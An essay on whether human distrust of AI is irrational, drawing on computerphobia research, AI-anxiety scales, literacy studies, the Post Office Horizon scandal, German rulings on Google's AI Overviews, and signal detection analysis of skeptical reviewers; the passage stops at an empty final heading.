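Fear, ignorance or prejudice would not prove a skeptic of AI wrong. A man who is terrified of dogs may be right that a particular dog bites. A psychological cause can explain a mistake only after someone has shown that there is one. Attributing a person's skepticism to such a cause is also a claim about her mind, so it needs its own evidence.

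### From railway fever to computerphobia

Fear of new machines had medical names long before computers. Bauer (1995), in *Technophobia*, describes "siderodromophobia," a nineteenth-century label for bad reactions to railways. These included fevers after a journey and mental agitation, which the sight of a passing locomotive could set off. In the twentieth century, some Americans called opposition to nuclear power "nuclear phobia." Bauer objects that such words are not neutral, because they make people's experience of a technology look like a clinical problem.

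According to Sanvitale's *Fear of Falling Behind and the Medicalization of Computer Attitudes* (2019), Timothy Jay published the first scholarly definition of computerphobia in 1981. He defined it as resistance to talking or thinking about computers, fear or anxiety toward them, and hostile or aggressive thoughts about them. As an example of aggressiveness, he cited a slogan from 1960s student protesters at Berkeley, who called for people to bend, fold and mutilate the punched cards that fed data into computers. Sanvitale argues that the protesters used the cards as a convenient symbol of the standardized society they objected to, and that they weren't afraid of technology.

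Questionnaires had the same fault. Researchers took agreement that "power will be concentrated in the hands of the technology elite" as a sign of a negative attitude, though a calm person could agree with that as a prediction. Nextgov's *Remember ‘Computerphobia?’* (2015) quotes a list of symptoms from a 1996 book that includes a fear of physically touching a computer, which sounds like a phobia, but also the feeling that a machine can replace you, which may be an accurate view of the job market.

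Some people were afraid of the technology. In the Los Angeles Times' *Widespread Consumer Fear of New Technology Found*, the psychologist Larry Rosen said that technophobia at its worst caused sweaty palms, heart palpitations and headaches. A 1990 meta-analysis by Rosen and Maguire found that experience with computers was not enough to eliminate computerphobia, but that psychological techniques had treated it successfully. This is good evidence that fear was the cause in the people who recovered, since relaxation exercises would be unlikely to change anyone's opinion of the technology elite. Sanvitale accepts that clinical cases existed, but many of the researchers agreed that most of the people they studied did not have an anxiety disorder.

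*Computer anxiety* (Powell, 2013), a later review of 276 articles from the 1990s and 2000s, defines the condition more narrowly as unease, apprehension or fear about using computers, which leaves out political opinions. In one of the reviewed studies, a survey of 187 part-time business students, those with more experience and training were less anxious, but so were those with better computer systems and more support from management. Some of the anxiety may therefore have been a sensible response to bad software, which treating the user would not have fixed. *Technophobia Amongst Older Adults in Ireland* cites a 1999 meta-analysis which found that computer anxiety led people to avoid computers, but that the questionnaires for measuring it were not compatible with one another, which makes scores hard to compare.

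### What AI-anxiety scales measure

Many current studies use the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in 2019. People rate 21 statements from 1 to 7, and researchers add up the ratings. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, describes the scale's four parts. Eight statements concern learning to use AI, six concern job losses, four concern "sociotechnical blindness" (the scale's term), and three concern humanlike AI.

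*AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* gives two sample statements. "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious" describes a feeling. "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job" may also describe a feeling, but people also use "I am afraid that" to introduce bad news. A labor economist who expects AI to replace jobs could rate this statement a 7 without feeling anxious.

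The total can hide this difference. Suppose the economist gives the highest rating, 7, to all 10 statements about jobs and sociotechnical blindness because she expects AI to do serious harm, and the lowest, 1, to the other 11 because she enjoys using it. Her total is 81. A man who expects no harm from AI but panics when he has to use it gives the opposite ratings, and his total is 87. Both are close to the midpoint of 84, so a study that reported only totals would make them look about equally anxious.

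Researchers also disagree about what the sociotechnical blindness part of the scale measures. The study of music students says it measures perceived risks of AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of oncology nurses, says it covers misconceptions about AI's autonomy and malfunctions, while *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* says it reflects an inability to understand how AI works internally. The same answer could therefore count as seeing a risk in one study and as a misunderstanding in another. Treating it as a misunderstanding is harder to defend in 2026, when even leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI are calling for a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

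Learning more about AI may not lower a person's AI anxiety score. *The predictive effects of AI anxiety on 21st-century skills* calls AI anxiety a "psychological condition," but adds that working with AI can replace early misconceptions with more complex concerns about its effects on ethics and society. A student whose concerns changed in this way could understand AI much better and still score as anxious as before.

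To separate dread from a forecast of harm, a scale has to ask about each on its own. For the forecast, researchers could ask for the probability of a specific event, such as AI eliminating the person's job within five years. For dread, they could ask about physical symptoms, and about avoiding tools that the person believes are safe and useful. They could then estimate

refusal = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × dread,

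where refusal is how often people decline to use an AI system, and *b* and *c* show how strongly each factor predicts it when the other is held constant. If *c* is close to zero, dread does not explain the refusals. A large *c* would support an explanation by fear without proving it, because people who refuse AI for other reasons get less practice and may be more nervous for that reason.

Researchers should also try the scale on people whose state of mind they already know. Experts who warn about AI and use it every day should score high on the forecast and low on dread. Patients in treatment for panic when using a computer should score high on dread, whatever they forecast.

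### Worry in opinion polls

Most Americans are worried about AI, but they don't necessarily refuse to use it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults from late September. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

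These questions are about national policy. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still want slower AI development, and the company leaders who call for a slowdown presumably do both. In the same poll, 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast, which suggests that the answers partly reflect political judgments, perhaps about whether the government will keep AI companies in check. The poll also found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

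Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern is losing his job. He pictures self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock. This worry would raise his score on the job-loss part of the anxiety scale, and in the 1980s it would have matched a listed symptom of computerphobia. But the worry is a forecast that evidence about self-driving trucks can support or weaken. It is also nearly the opposite of algorithm aversion, because he worries that the machine will do his work well enough to replace him.

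AP-NORC did ask about using AI for election information. Only 21% had used it or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 12% to find out how to vote. This still doesn't show that the others refused to use it. Some may already have known how to vote, and others may have preferred an official website. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people why they didn't use AI and whether they would if it were as accurate as the alternative.

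### Whether skeptics know less about AI

People who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, as Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. Most people in each of the four groups they surveyed expected the opposite. Between 64% and 74% of each group said that people who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

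Tully and colleagues found the opposite in most of their seven studies. They measured AI literacy with multiple-choice tests of 25 or 17 questions rather than self-ratings. In one study, 1,006 people representative of the US population said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for five tasks, such as creating a recipe or making up a funny story. Preference for AI was 0.1 points lower on a seven-point scale for each additional correct answer. Another study asked 401 people how often they had used AI tools in the past six months. People with lower literacy scores had used them more, and differences in general knowledge, openness to technology and desire for independence did not explain this.

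Tully and colleagues think that people who don't know how AI works find it magical, and that this awe makes them want to use it. People with lower literacy scores agreed more often with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical." But in the study of five tasks, this belief accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link between literacy and receptivity, so most of the link needs another explanation.

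A group can be more afraid of AI than others and still be more willing to use it. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores were more afraid of what AI would do to humanity and thought it less capable, but they were slightly more interested in AI products.

The link between literacy and receptivity to AI also depends on the kind of task. In the last study, 1,006 people rated their preference for a human or an AI on ten tasks. Half the participants saw tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The others saw related tasks that seem to need them less, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People with higher literacy were less receptive to AI for the first set and more receptive for the second. The published estimates imply that ratings for the two sets differed by about 0.6 points among people whose literacy was one standard deviation below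 average, and by about 1.7 points among those one standard deviation above.

The participants who knew more were therefore more selective rather than simply more negative. If the same is true of physicians, those who know more about AI should be more willing to accept its help with a calculation such as heart attack risk, and a physician who rejects this help might indeed know too little about AI.

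These studies have several limits:

- Tully and colleagues measured literacy but did not change it, so they can't show that teaching people about AI would make them less receptive.
- In the studies of individuals that reported one overall link, literacy accounted for between 0.5% and 10% of the variation in receptivity. Nobody can tell from one person's refusal how much she knows.
- In a comparison of 27 countries, the link shrank by about 40% once the researchers allowed for differences in health, education and income.
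- People who answer carelessly would get low literacy scores and would also distinguish less between tasks. The researchers screened out people who failed attention checks in most of the studies, but such checks do not catch everyone.

Other research finds that knowledge makes people more willing to use algorithms. Antoniou cites a 2024 study in which information about an algorithm's performance made participants more willing to rely on it, although they still used it less than they should have. Tully and colleagues cite a study in which consumers who had been refused a service by an algorithm were less dissatisfied if they were told what the algorithm was meant to achieve.

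These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. A literacy test covers how AI works in general, whereas participants in the 2024 study were told how well one algorithm performed. A physician could answer every test question correctly and still not know how often her hospital's system misses a heart attack.

The best way to test an explanation by ignorance is to supply the missing information. A hospital could give a random half of its physicians the system's record on local patients and see whether they follow the system's advice more often than the others. It should run the same test with a system that has a poor record. If physicians become more willing to follow both systems, the information has made them more deferential without making them better at judging AI.

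### Whether distrust of AI is a prejudice

In 2023, Turel and Kalhan proposed that people have an unconscious prejudice against AI, which they see as a different and threatening "species." To look for it, they used the implicit association test, which researchers also use to study prejudice against groups of people. In a test of this kind, participants sort words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, words about AI might share a key with words such as "unreliable," and words about humans might share the other key with words such as "honest." The next round switches the pairings. A common score is

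(average time with AI and "honest" together − average time with AI and "unreliable" together) / standard deviation of all the times.

If a woman takes 900 milliseconds on average in the first case and 800 in the second, and the standard deviation is 250, her score is 0.4. A positive score means she links AI with unreliability more easily than with honesty.

On average, Turel and Kalhan's participants had an implicit bias against AI. In two studies, with 675 and 317 people, participants were willing to take some advice from an algorithm, but those with a stronger bias took less. The bias affected their decisions less once they learned how well the algorithm performed.

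This last result weakens the comparison with prejudice. A stubbornly prejudiced person keeps relying on a stereotype after seeing what an individual can do. A reasonable person also starts with expectations about a category, but relies on them less as she learns about the individual case.

Antoniou's model separates beliefs about ability from dislike. It extends a model that economists built to study discrimination against women. In that model, better evidence reduces the effect of low expectations but not of dislike, so the bias against AI resembled low expectations more than dislike.

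Antoniou reports that the bias was also stronger when AI was compared with human experts than with people similar to the participants. Anyone who knows that experts are usually more reliable than laypeople would tend to show the same pattern. A quick association between AI and unreliability could come from prejudice or from having caught a chatbot inventing facts.

The analogy with prejudice against people also fails because a program has no claim to fair treatment. An employer who rejects a woman because of an average for women wrongs her even if the average is accurate, because she has a claim to be treated fairly as an individual. A physician who unfairly dismisses a program's estimate of heart attack risk wrongs the patient who gets worse care. Woods objects to robophobia for the same reason.

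Even so, judging AI systems by their category can be a serious mistake. Two systems built on the same model may share its faults, so a failure in one is some evidence about the other. But the tests of how often models guess showed that products also differ widely. If someone refuses to look at the record of a system that reads heart tracings because she has seen a chatbot invent a court case, she is relying on the category instead of evidence she could easily get.

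### Evidence that would identify the cause

A hospital that has ruled out the physician's reasons can test the three explanations, because they predict different reactions. Each row of the table describes a test the hospital could try using a system with a good record.

| What the hospital does | If the cause is fear | If the cause is ignorance | If the cause is prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows her the system's record on patients like hers | She believes it but still avoids the system | She follows the system more often | She finds fault with the record or gives it little weight |
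| In a training exercise, presents advisers with equal records, some human and some AI | She is uneasy only with the AI | She treats them alike | She follows the human more |
| Lets her practice on old cases, where no patient can come to harm | Her unease fades with practice | She improves if she learns the correct answers | She changes little, even when she learns the correct answers |

Fear is the right explanation when a man accepts the safety figures for driverless taxis and wants to ride in one, but can't get in because his heart is racing. He might say himself that he is afraid, and gradual practice might help him more than seeing more figures. A physician's distrust of a system is due to ignorance if she remembers an old version and changes her mind when she sees how the new one performs.

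Prejudice is the hardest of the three to establish, because the hospital has to show that she treats equal records unequally. Some participants in Kotzian and colleagues' study came close to doing this when they noticed a human's better record but overlooked an algorithm's. A single implicit association score would not be enough, since it does not show where the association came from or whether she acts on it.

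The causes can also occur together. A nurse who is nervous about a system may avoid the training session that would have shown her how well it works, and the hospital might then have to address her fear before the information could help. If the physician doesn't react in any of the ways in the table, the hospital should ask her again why she objects to the system, because it may have missed a reason.

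## Ask who is entitled to call the distrust irrational

All the tests so far leave the judgment to the hospital's managers, who ask the physician for her reasons, decide which ones are good and interpret how she reacts to the evidence. But the administrator who called the physician irrational may have signed the contract for the AI system, and may look foolish if physicians ignore it.

The administrator's interest is a reason to check her verdict, but it doesn't make her wrong. Waymo had an incentive to pick flattering crash figures, yet an outside study found almost the same reduction in injuries as the company had reported. People are entitled to call someone's distrust irrational only if they have evidence that the distrustful person ignored or could easily have obtained, and are willing to let others inspect it.

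### What each party knows and stands to gain

| Who gives the verdict | What they are likely to know | What they gain if people accept the AI | What they risk if it is worse than they think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results and reported faults from all customers | Sales | Lawsuits and lost customers, often years later |
| Employer | Local results and complaints, if anyone collects them | Savings, and a purchase that looks wise | Liability, and harm to the people it serves |
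| Researcher | How participants behaved, and how accurate the AI was in the study | A clear finding, perhaps more funding | Reputation |
| Regulator | What companies report, plus any tests it orders | Credit for economic growth | Blame for a scandal |
| User, such as the physician | Individual cases, including details the AI lacks | Less work, and something to share the blame | Job and reputation |
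| Person affected, such as the patient | His own history, and how institutions have treated him | Better decisions, if the AI is good | Health, money or liberty |

People who reject an AI have interests too. A physician may want to protect her status, and a taxi driver may want to keep his job. But the developer usually sees more of a system's faults than anyone else, including the person with the most to lose, who sees only his own case.

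The law can reinforce this imbalance. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, note that the European Union leaves the assessment of an AI system's risks mostly to the companies themselves, and that neither European nor German law requires anyone to consult the public. Yet somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because accuracy figures cannot settle that. The people affected may have no choice about the technology, as when one side in a legal dispute prepares its case with AI and the other side has to deal with the result.

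Technical knowledge doesn't by itself qualify someone to call the distrust irrational either. Kieslich and colleagues cite a finding that people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks. This is a reason to hear from people outside the field, though it doesn't show that they estimate the risks correctly.

### How the goal can decide the verdict

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the slow uptake of AI as a "bottleneck to harnessing AI's full potential." The causes it lists include "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology," complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and limiting its risks. It calls for a "try-first" culture.

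This is probably true as a statement about causes, since people who distrust a technology are slower to adopt it. But when adoption is the goal, distrust can only appear as an obstacle. A hospital that turned down a sepsis alert because the alert missed two-thirds of cases would count as a slow adopter, just like a hospital that never looked at the evidence. The list also separates distrust from the lack of standards, but a hospital has good reason to distrust a system if it can't tell whether anyone has tested it properly. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration does call for more evaluation of AI systems, and it is right that delay can hurt patients whom a good system would have helped.

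Researchers can build the same goal into their work. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, report that research on visual explanations of AI set out to "enhance trust," partly because researchers assumed users were critical and unlikely to adopt AI. In 2025, Marai's group saw clinicians trust a medical prediction tool unconditionally in cases where the group knew some of the predictions were wrong. A study that measured success by higher trust would count this as a good result.

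The UK Ministry of Justice started from the opposite worry. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, published in January 2025, it asked whether courts' presumption in favor of computer evidence was "fit for purpose in the modern world." It asked because of what had happened at the Post Office. The question calls for a justification of trust in software. This framing can also bias the answer, because officials who look only for excessive trust will miss people who reject good software.

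### The Post Office Horizon case

Subpostmasters run local branches for the British Post Office, which held them personally liable for money missing from their accounts. In 1999 the Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing when it was not. Horizon was not AI, but the subpostmasters who doubted it had the same problem as anyone who doubts an AI that their employer trusts.

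English law had just made such doubts harder to prove. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who used computer evidence in court had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed that courts instead presume that computers work. The Post Office's criminal lawyers supported the change and called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint," according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. The repeal of section 69 took effect in 2000. From then on, a court would accept a shortfall in the computer's records as evidence of a real shortfall unless the defendant could show that the computer had gone wrong, as Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*.

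Seema Misra ran a post office in West Byfleet, Surrey. She blamed the Horizon software for her shortfalls, and her lawyers asked for more of its data. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Afterward, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon." He was treating a complaint about the software as a fault in the people who complained, as people also do when they carelessly accuse others of algorithm aversion.

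Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on computer evidence, according to the Law Gazette. Before the Horizon software was introduced, courts had convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year. Computer Weekly puts the increase at 766%, which implies about 52 a year. If the rate of dishonesty had stayed the same, about 46 of those 52 cases needed another explanation. Horizon might have caught thieves whom the old accounts had missed, but investigators could have tested this by looking for the stolen money. An increase this large was a reason to examine the software before accusing so many people.

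The subpostmasters were poorly placed to examine the software. They saw only their own accounts, and the Post Office's helpline told many of them that nobody else was having trouble. The Post Office and Fujitsu could see complaints from the whole country. Suppose each complaint multiplies the odds that the software is faulty by only 1.5. One complaint then changes little, but 20 independent ones multiply the odds by more than 3,000. The Post Office therefore had far stronger evidence than any subpostmaster it accused.

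The subpostmasters' case became convincing when they pooled their evidence. A group of 555 claimants sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) reports that legal costs and payments to the lawsuit's funders consumed much of the claimants' settlement.

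A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The organization nevertheless kept up the fiction that the data was always accurate. The inquiry also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. By October 2026 the authorities had settled about 87% of compensation claims, and the cost had passed £1.7 billion (Lloyd, 2026, *Post Office scandal*). At the end of November, police said they were focusing on 15 suspects (NewsNow, *Horizon Scandal News*).

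The presumption about computers was only one cause. The Post Office also failed in its existing duty as a prosecutor to disclose evidence that would help the defense. Section 69 might not have saved Misra, because courts had demanded little proof under it. In 1993, for example, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working. The case is famous partly because the doubters were right. Some people who blame the software presumably did take the money, but few newspapers write about them.

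Computer Weekly says the rules on computer evidence have not changed. A minister, Lord Stockwood, has since hinted at a change, according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. The main objection is that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, as the ministry warned in the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), a response from CILEX, which represents legal executives, predicts that courts would soon settle on what proof they need and that the burden would then ease. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because police now use AI systems whose outputs are only probabilities. Some of those outputs will be wrong even when the system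 works as designed, so proof that it was working would not be enough.

### Sheep farmers and the deficit model

Many experts assume that people distrust them for lack of knowledge, and that more information will fix this. Critics call this assumption the deficit model. The British sociologist Brian Wynne challenged it in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), using interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England.

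After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain washed radioactive cesium onto the Cumbrian hills. In June the government banned the sale of sheep from the affected area and expected the ban to last three weeks. Its scientists were relying on what they knew about clay soils, which bind cesium so that plants cannot absorb it. But the hills were peaty, so the grass kept absorbing cesium and the sheep kept eating it. The government extended the ban, and some restrictions in the area lasted until 2012.

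The farmers also knew things the scientists did not. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce contamination, scientists spread it on fenced plots and put sheep inside. Farmers objected that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

The scientists' predictions about cesium were wrong for the farmers' soil, so teaching the farmers about cesium would not have removed their distrust. The farmers were judging the experts by their record and their understanding of local conditions, as a physician might judge an AI system. Before concluding that someone's distrust comes from ignorance, an expert should ask what that person knows that is missing from the model.

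### When the human is not the trusted alternative

Studies of algorithm aversion often treat the human as the option people normally trust. Min Kyung Lee and Katherine Rich questioned this in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?* (2021). They asked people in the United States to judge a skin cancer screening decision made by either an AI or a human physician. They focused on Black participants and measured medical mistrust, the expectation that the health care system will treat one's own group badly.

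People with little medical mistrust trusted the physician more than the AI, but Black participants with high mistrust did not. Averaging over all participants would hide this difference, and a hospital relying on that average could wrongly assume that having a human in the room will reassure every patient. Some patients distrust the hospital itself and see the AI as another part of it.

Good evidence can support this kind of distrust. From 1932 to 1972, US government researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis to study the disease. Developers have often trained skin disease software mainly on pictures of light skin. A Black patient who doubts that such a system will work for her is making a prediction that a hospital can test.

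In *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (2023), Bran Knowles and colleagues argue that auditors' lists of what makes AI trustworthy reflect the view of privileged people, whom AI seldom harms. Someone whom the welfare office has repeatedly treated as a suspected cheat may resist a fraud-detection system even if it passes an audit, because she objects to what the office uses it for. Knowles and colleagues consider distrust healthy when AI helps to marginalize people further. This is a strong argument against treating an audit as conclusive, but we still need evidence about each system to know whether it has this effect.

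### When the distrustful are wrong

Having been harmed does not make a person's later distrust accurate. British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, until the government announced in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably infected people. Two years later, a paper suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Parents had good reason to be wary of official reassurance, and by 2004 only about 80% of young children in England were getting the vaccine. But the experts were right about the vaccine. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found no more autism among those who had received it. Refusing it left children exposed to measles, including some whose parents had not refused.

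Bayes' rule shows where the parents' reasoning could go wrong. The weight of an official's statement that something is safe depends on the ratio

P(official says "safe" if it is safe) / P(official says "safe" if it is dangerous).

If officials would say "safe" in both cases, the ratio is 1 and their statement is not evidence either way. A parent should then ignore it and rely on the other evidence. She should not conclude from the statement that the vaccine is dangerous, because that would require a ratio below 1. Similarly, a physician who catches a vendor exaggerating can disregard the vendor's brochure, but she still has to consider independent test results.

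Distrustful people therefore deserve a hearing and an answer, though they may be wrong. Their history is often the best guide to what others should test, but the test has to show whether the fear is correct.

### Who has to do the doubting

Companies often warn users to check AI output. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich considered whether such a warning moves responsibility to the user (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies had sued Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. When someone typed one company's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam." The overview for that search answered yes and described subscription traps and other shady practices. It had confused the publishers with unrelated firms, though none of the linked pages connected them.

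Google argued that users could follow the links and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defense because the overview was a complete statement that readers could understand on its own. It also contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

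They also considered who could have prevented the harm. Google could have compared its overview with the pages behind it, but did not, even after the publishers complained. The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the false claims. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the victims of less obvious ones would have no adequate remedy.

The ruling is an interim injunction, and the court rejected part of the publishers' request (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google said it would appeal and called the errors "specific and narrow" (Reuters, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). It also says the vast majority of its overviews are accurate (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). That may be true, but overall accuracy doesn't help a company that loses customers over a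 false overview.

In September a court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling in a case about AI Mode, in which Google's AI writes longer answers. AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the doctor complained the day he found out and that Google declined to act. The court thought Google could have found the mistake by putting his objections to its own AI.

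If, as Google argues in its defense, reasonable people know they must check every AI answer, nobody can call a person averse for ignoring those answers and going straight to the sources. A company cannot fairly criticize people both for doubting its product and for trusting it when it is wrong.

Users still have to do some of the checking. Both German cases concerned harm to third parties, so they don't settle whether a reader who invests her savings based on an AI summary can blame the company. She knows which decisions matter to her and can check those. But if a million readers each spend two minutes verifying the same claim, they spend more than 33,000 hours on something the company could have checked once. And if readers ignore a warning, it doesn't help the person harmed by a false claim.

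### A procedure for reaching the verdict

The hospital can use the following procedure before it calls anyone's distrust irrational.

1. **Disclose interests.** The administrator says whether she chose the system or has a savings target that depends on it. The physician says whether she fears for her position. If either has a lot at stake, someone from outside the department should judge the evidence.

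2. **Publish the evidence.** This includes the system's local results, its known faults and the number of complaints, as well as any validation at other hospitals. A nurse who can see that 40 colleagues have reported the same problem will not think she is the only one. The hospital should remove anything that identifies patients, but a vendor's wish for secrecy is a weak reason to withhold error rates from the people who must rely on them.

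3. **Let the distrustful choose some of the tests.** Black patients might ask how the system performs on patients like them, and night nurses might ask how it performs when laboratory results arrive late. Both sides should write down beforehand what result would change their minds. They should also repeat any alarming result on new cases, because 20 independent tests of a sound system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

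4. **Assign the burden of proof by who bears the loss.** Anyone who wants to impose a risk on somebody else should have to justify it. If the hospital wants physicians to follow the system by default, it has to show that patients will be at least as safe. Once it has shown this, a physician who overrides the system also has to give a reason, because her patient bears the loss if she is wrong. A patient who refuses the system for his own care needs to justify himself to nobody, as long as the refusal costs only him.

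The fourth step matters most when an organization uses a system's output to accuse someone. Let *q* be the chance that the accusation comes from a fault in the system, *L* the loss to a person whom it falsely accuses, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

*q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one accusation in 100 comes from a system fault, each false accusation costs an innocent person £500,000, and the operator can check its own records for £500. The expected loss is £5,000 per accusation, ten times the cost of the check. But if the accused has to pay for the check, she may need £20,000 for an expert who has never seen the system. An operator that bears none of the loss also saves £500 each time it skips the check. The operator should therefore bear the burden of proof and have to show that its system was working before it acts on an accusation.

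## Put skeptical users to work in oversight

Suppose the hospital concludes that the physician distrusts the AI system more than its record justifies. It could try to change her mind, or it could assign her to check the system's output. Someone who expects mistakes may look harder for them, but she may also reject a lot of good advice. Whether people labeled averse make better reviewers depends on how often they catch real mistakes, how often they reject good advice, and the consequences of each.

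### An experiment with emissions tables

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Each screen showed a table and the AI's reading of one figure in it. The researchers had in fact written the readings themselves, and included the kinds of mistakes that language models had made with such tables, such as taking a figure from the wrong year.

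Each person checked ten readings. Depending on the group, the first three were all correct or all wrong. The researchers scored only the other seven, four of which were wrong. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The half with less favorable attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more of the correct readings. The link between attitude and accuracy remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

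People who had not taken the attitude survey performed much like those who favored AI. An organization that recruits reviewers in the usual way may therefore end up with few skeptics. Beck and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do and may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems.

The experiment gives limited support for using skeptics as reviewers. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something that often goes with skepticism, such as a careful temperament, may explain the result. They also never attributed the readings to a human, so the skeptics may have been strict with everyone rather than averse to AI.

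The mix of readings is a bigger problem because four of the seven were wrong. Someone who rejected every reading without looking would score 57%, compared with 43% for someone who accepted every reading, so any inclination to reject tended to raise a person's score. Most systems that a hospital would consider using are wrong far less often. To predict how skeptics would do with a better system, we have to separate their ability to recognize wrong readings from their inclination to reject readings, because a single accuracy score combines the two.

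### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory measures a reviewer's wariness separately from her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. It represents how suspicious each output looks to her as a number. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some mistakes look fine and some correct outputs look odd. Discrimination is the distance between the averages for wrong and correct outputs. The threshold is how suspicious an output has to look before she objects. A warier reviewer has a lower threshold, so she catches more errors and raises more false alarms, but her discrimination may be no better.

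If the impressions follow two bell curves of the same width, discrimination is

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct outputs rejected).

The symbol *d*′ is pronounced "d-prime," and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is about 0.84 and *z*(20%) is about −0.84. A reviewer who rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often has a *d*′ of 0.

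Reviewer A, a skeptic, catches 80% of errors and rejects 20% of correct outputs. Reviewer B catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs. The table shows how each would do reviewing 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 25 |
| Misses | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms | 190 | 47.5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 93% |
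| Accuracy if four in seven outputs were wrong | 80% | 69% |

The two reviewers are almost equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but A objects more readily. She catches 15 errors that B would miss and raises 142.5 more false alarms, or 9.5 for each extra error caught. Colleagues could easily call her averse, since 190 of her 230 objections are mistaken. She is a better reviewer than B only if missing an error does more harm than raising 9.5 false alarms.

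Accuracy is a poor guide to this choice. B is more accurate than A, but someone who accepted all 1,000 outputs without reading them would be more accurate than either, at 95%. At the error rate in the emissions experiment, A would be more accurate than B, even if both reviewed exactly as before. A lower threshold could therefore explain the skeptics' higher accuracy in that experiment, even if they were no better at recognizing errors. Beck and colleagues did not estimate discrimination separately.

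The best threshold depends on how common errors are as well as on what they cost. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost low should object when

P(output is wrong) / P(output is correct) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

When 5% of outputs contain errors, A's threshold is about right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and B's is about right if a miss is 5 times as bad. Anyone who calls either of them biased has to say how much worse they think a miss is than a false alarm. If the system became much more accurate, A would probably need to raise her threshold.

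Reviewers may also set a higher threshold for objecting when it takes more effort. Beck and colleagues made half their participants type in the correct value whenever they rejected a reading. This group rejected fewer readings, so it missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Its accuracy hardly differed from the other half's (68% against 66%). An employer who saw objections fall might think reviewers had come to trust the AI, when they were only avoiding extra work.

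### Knowing what to look for

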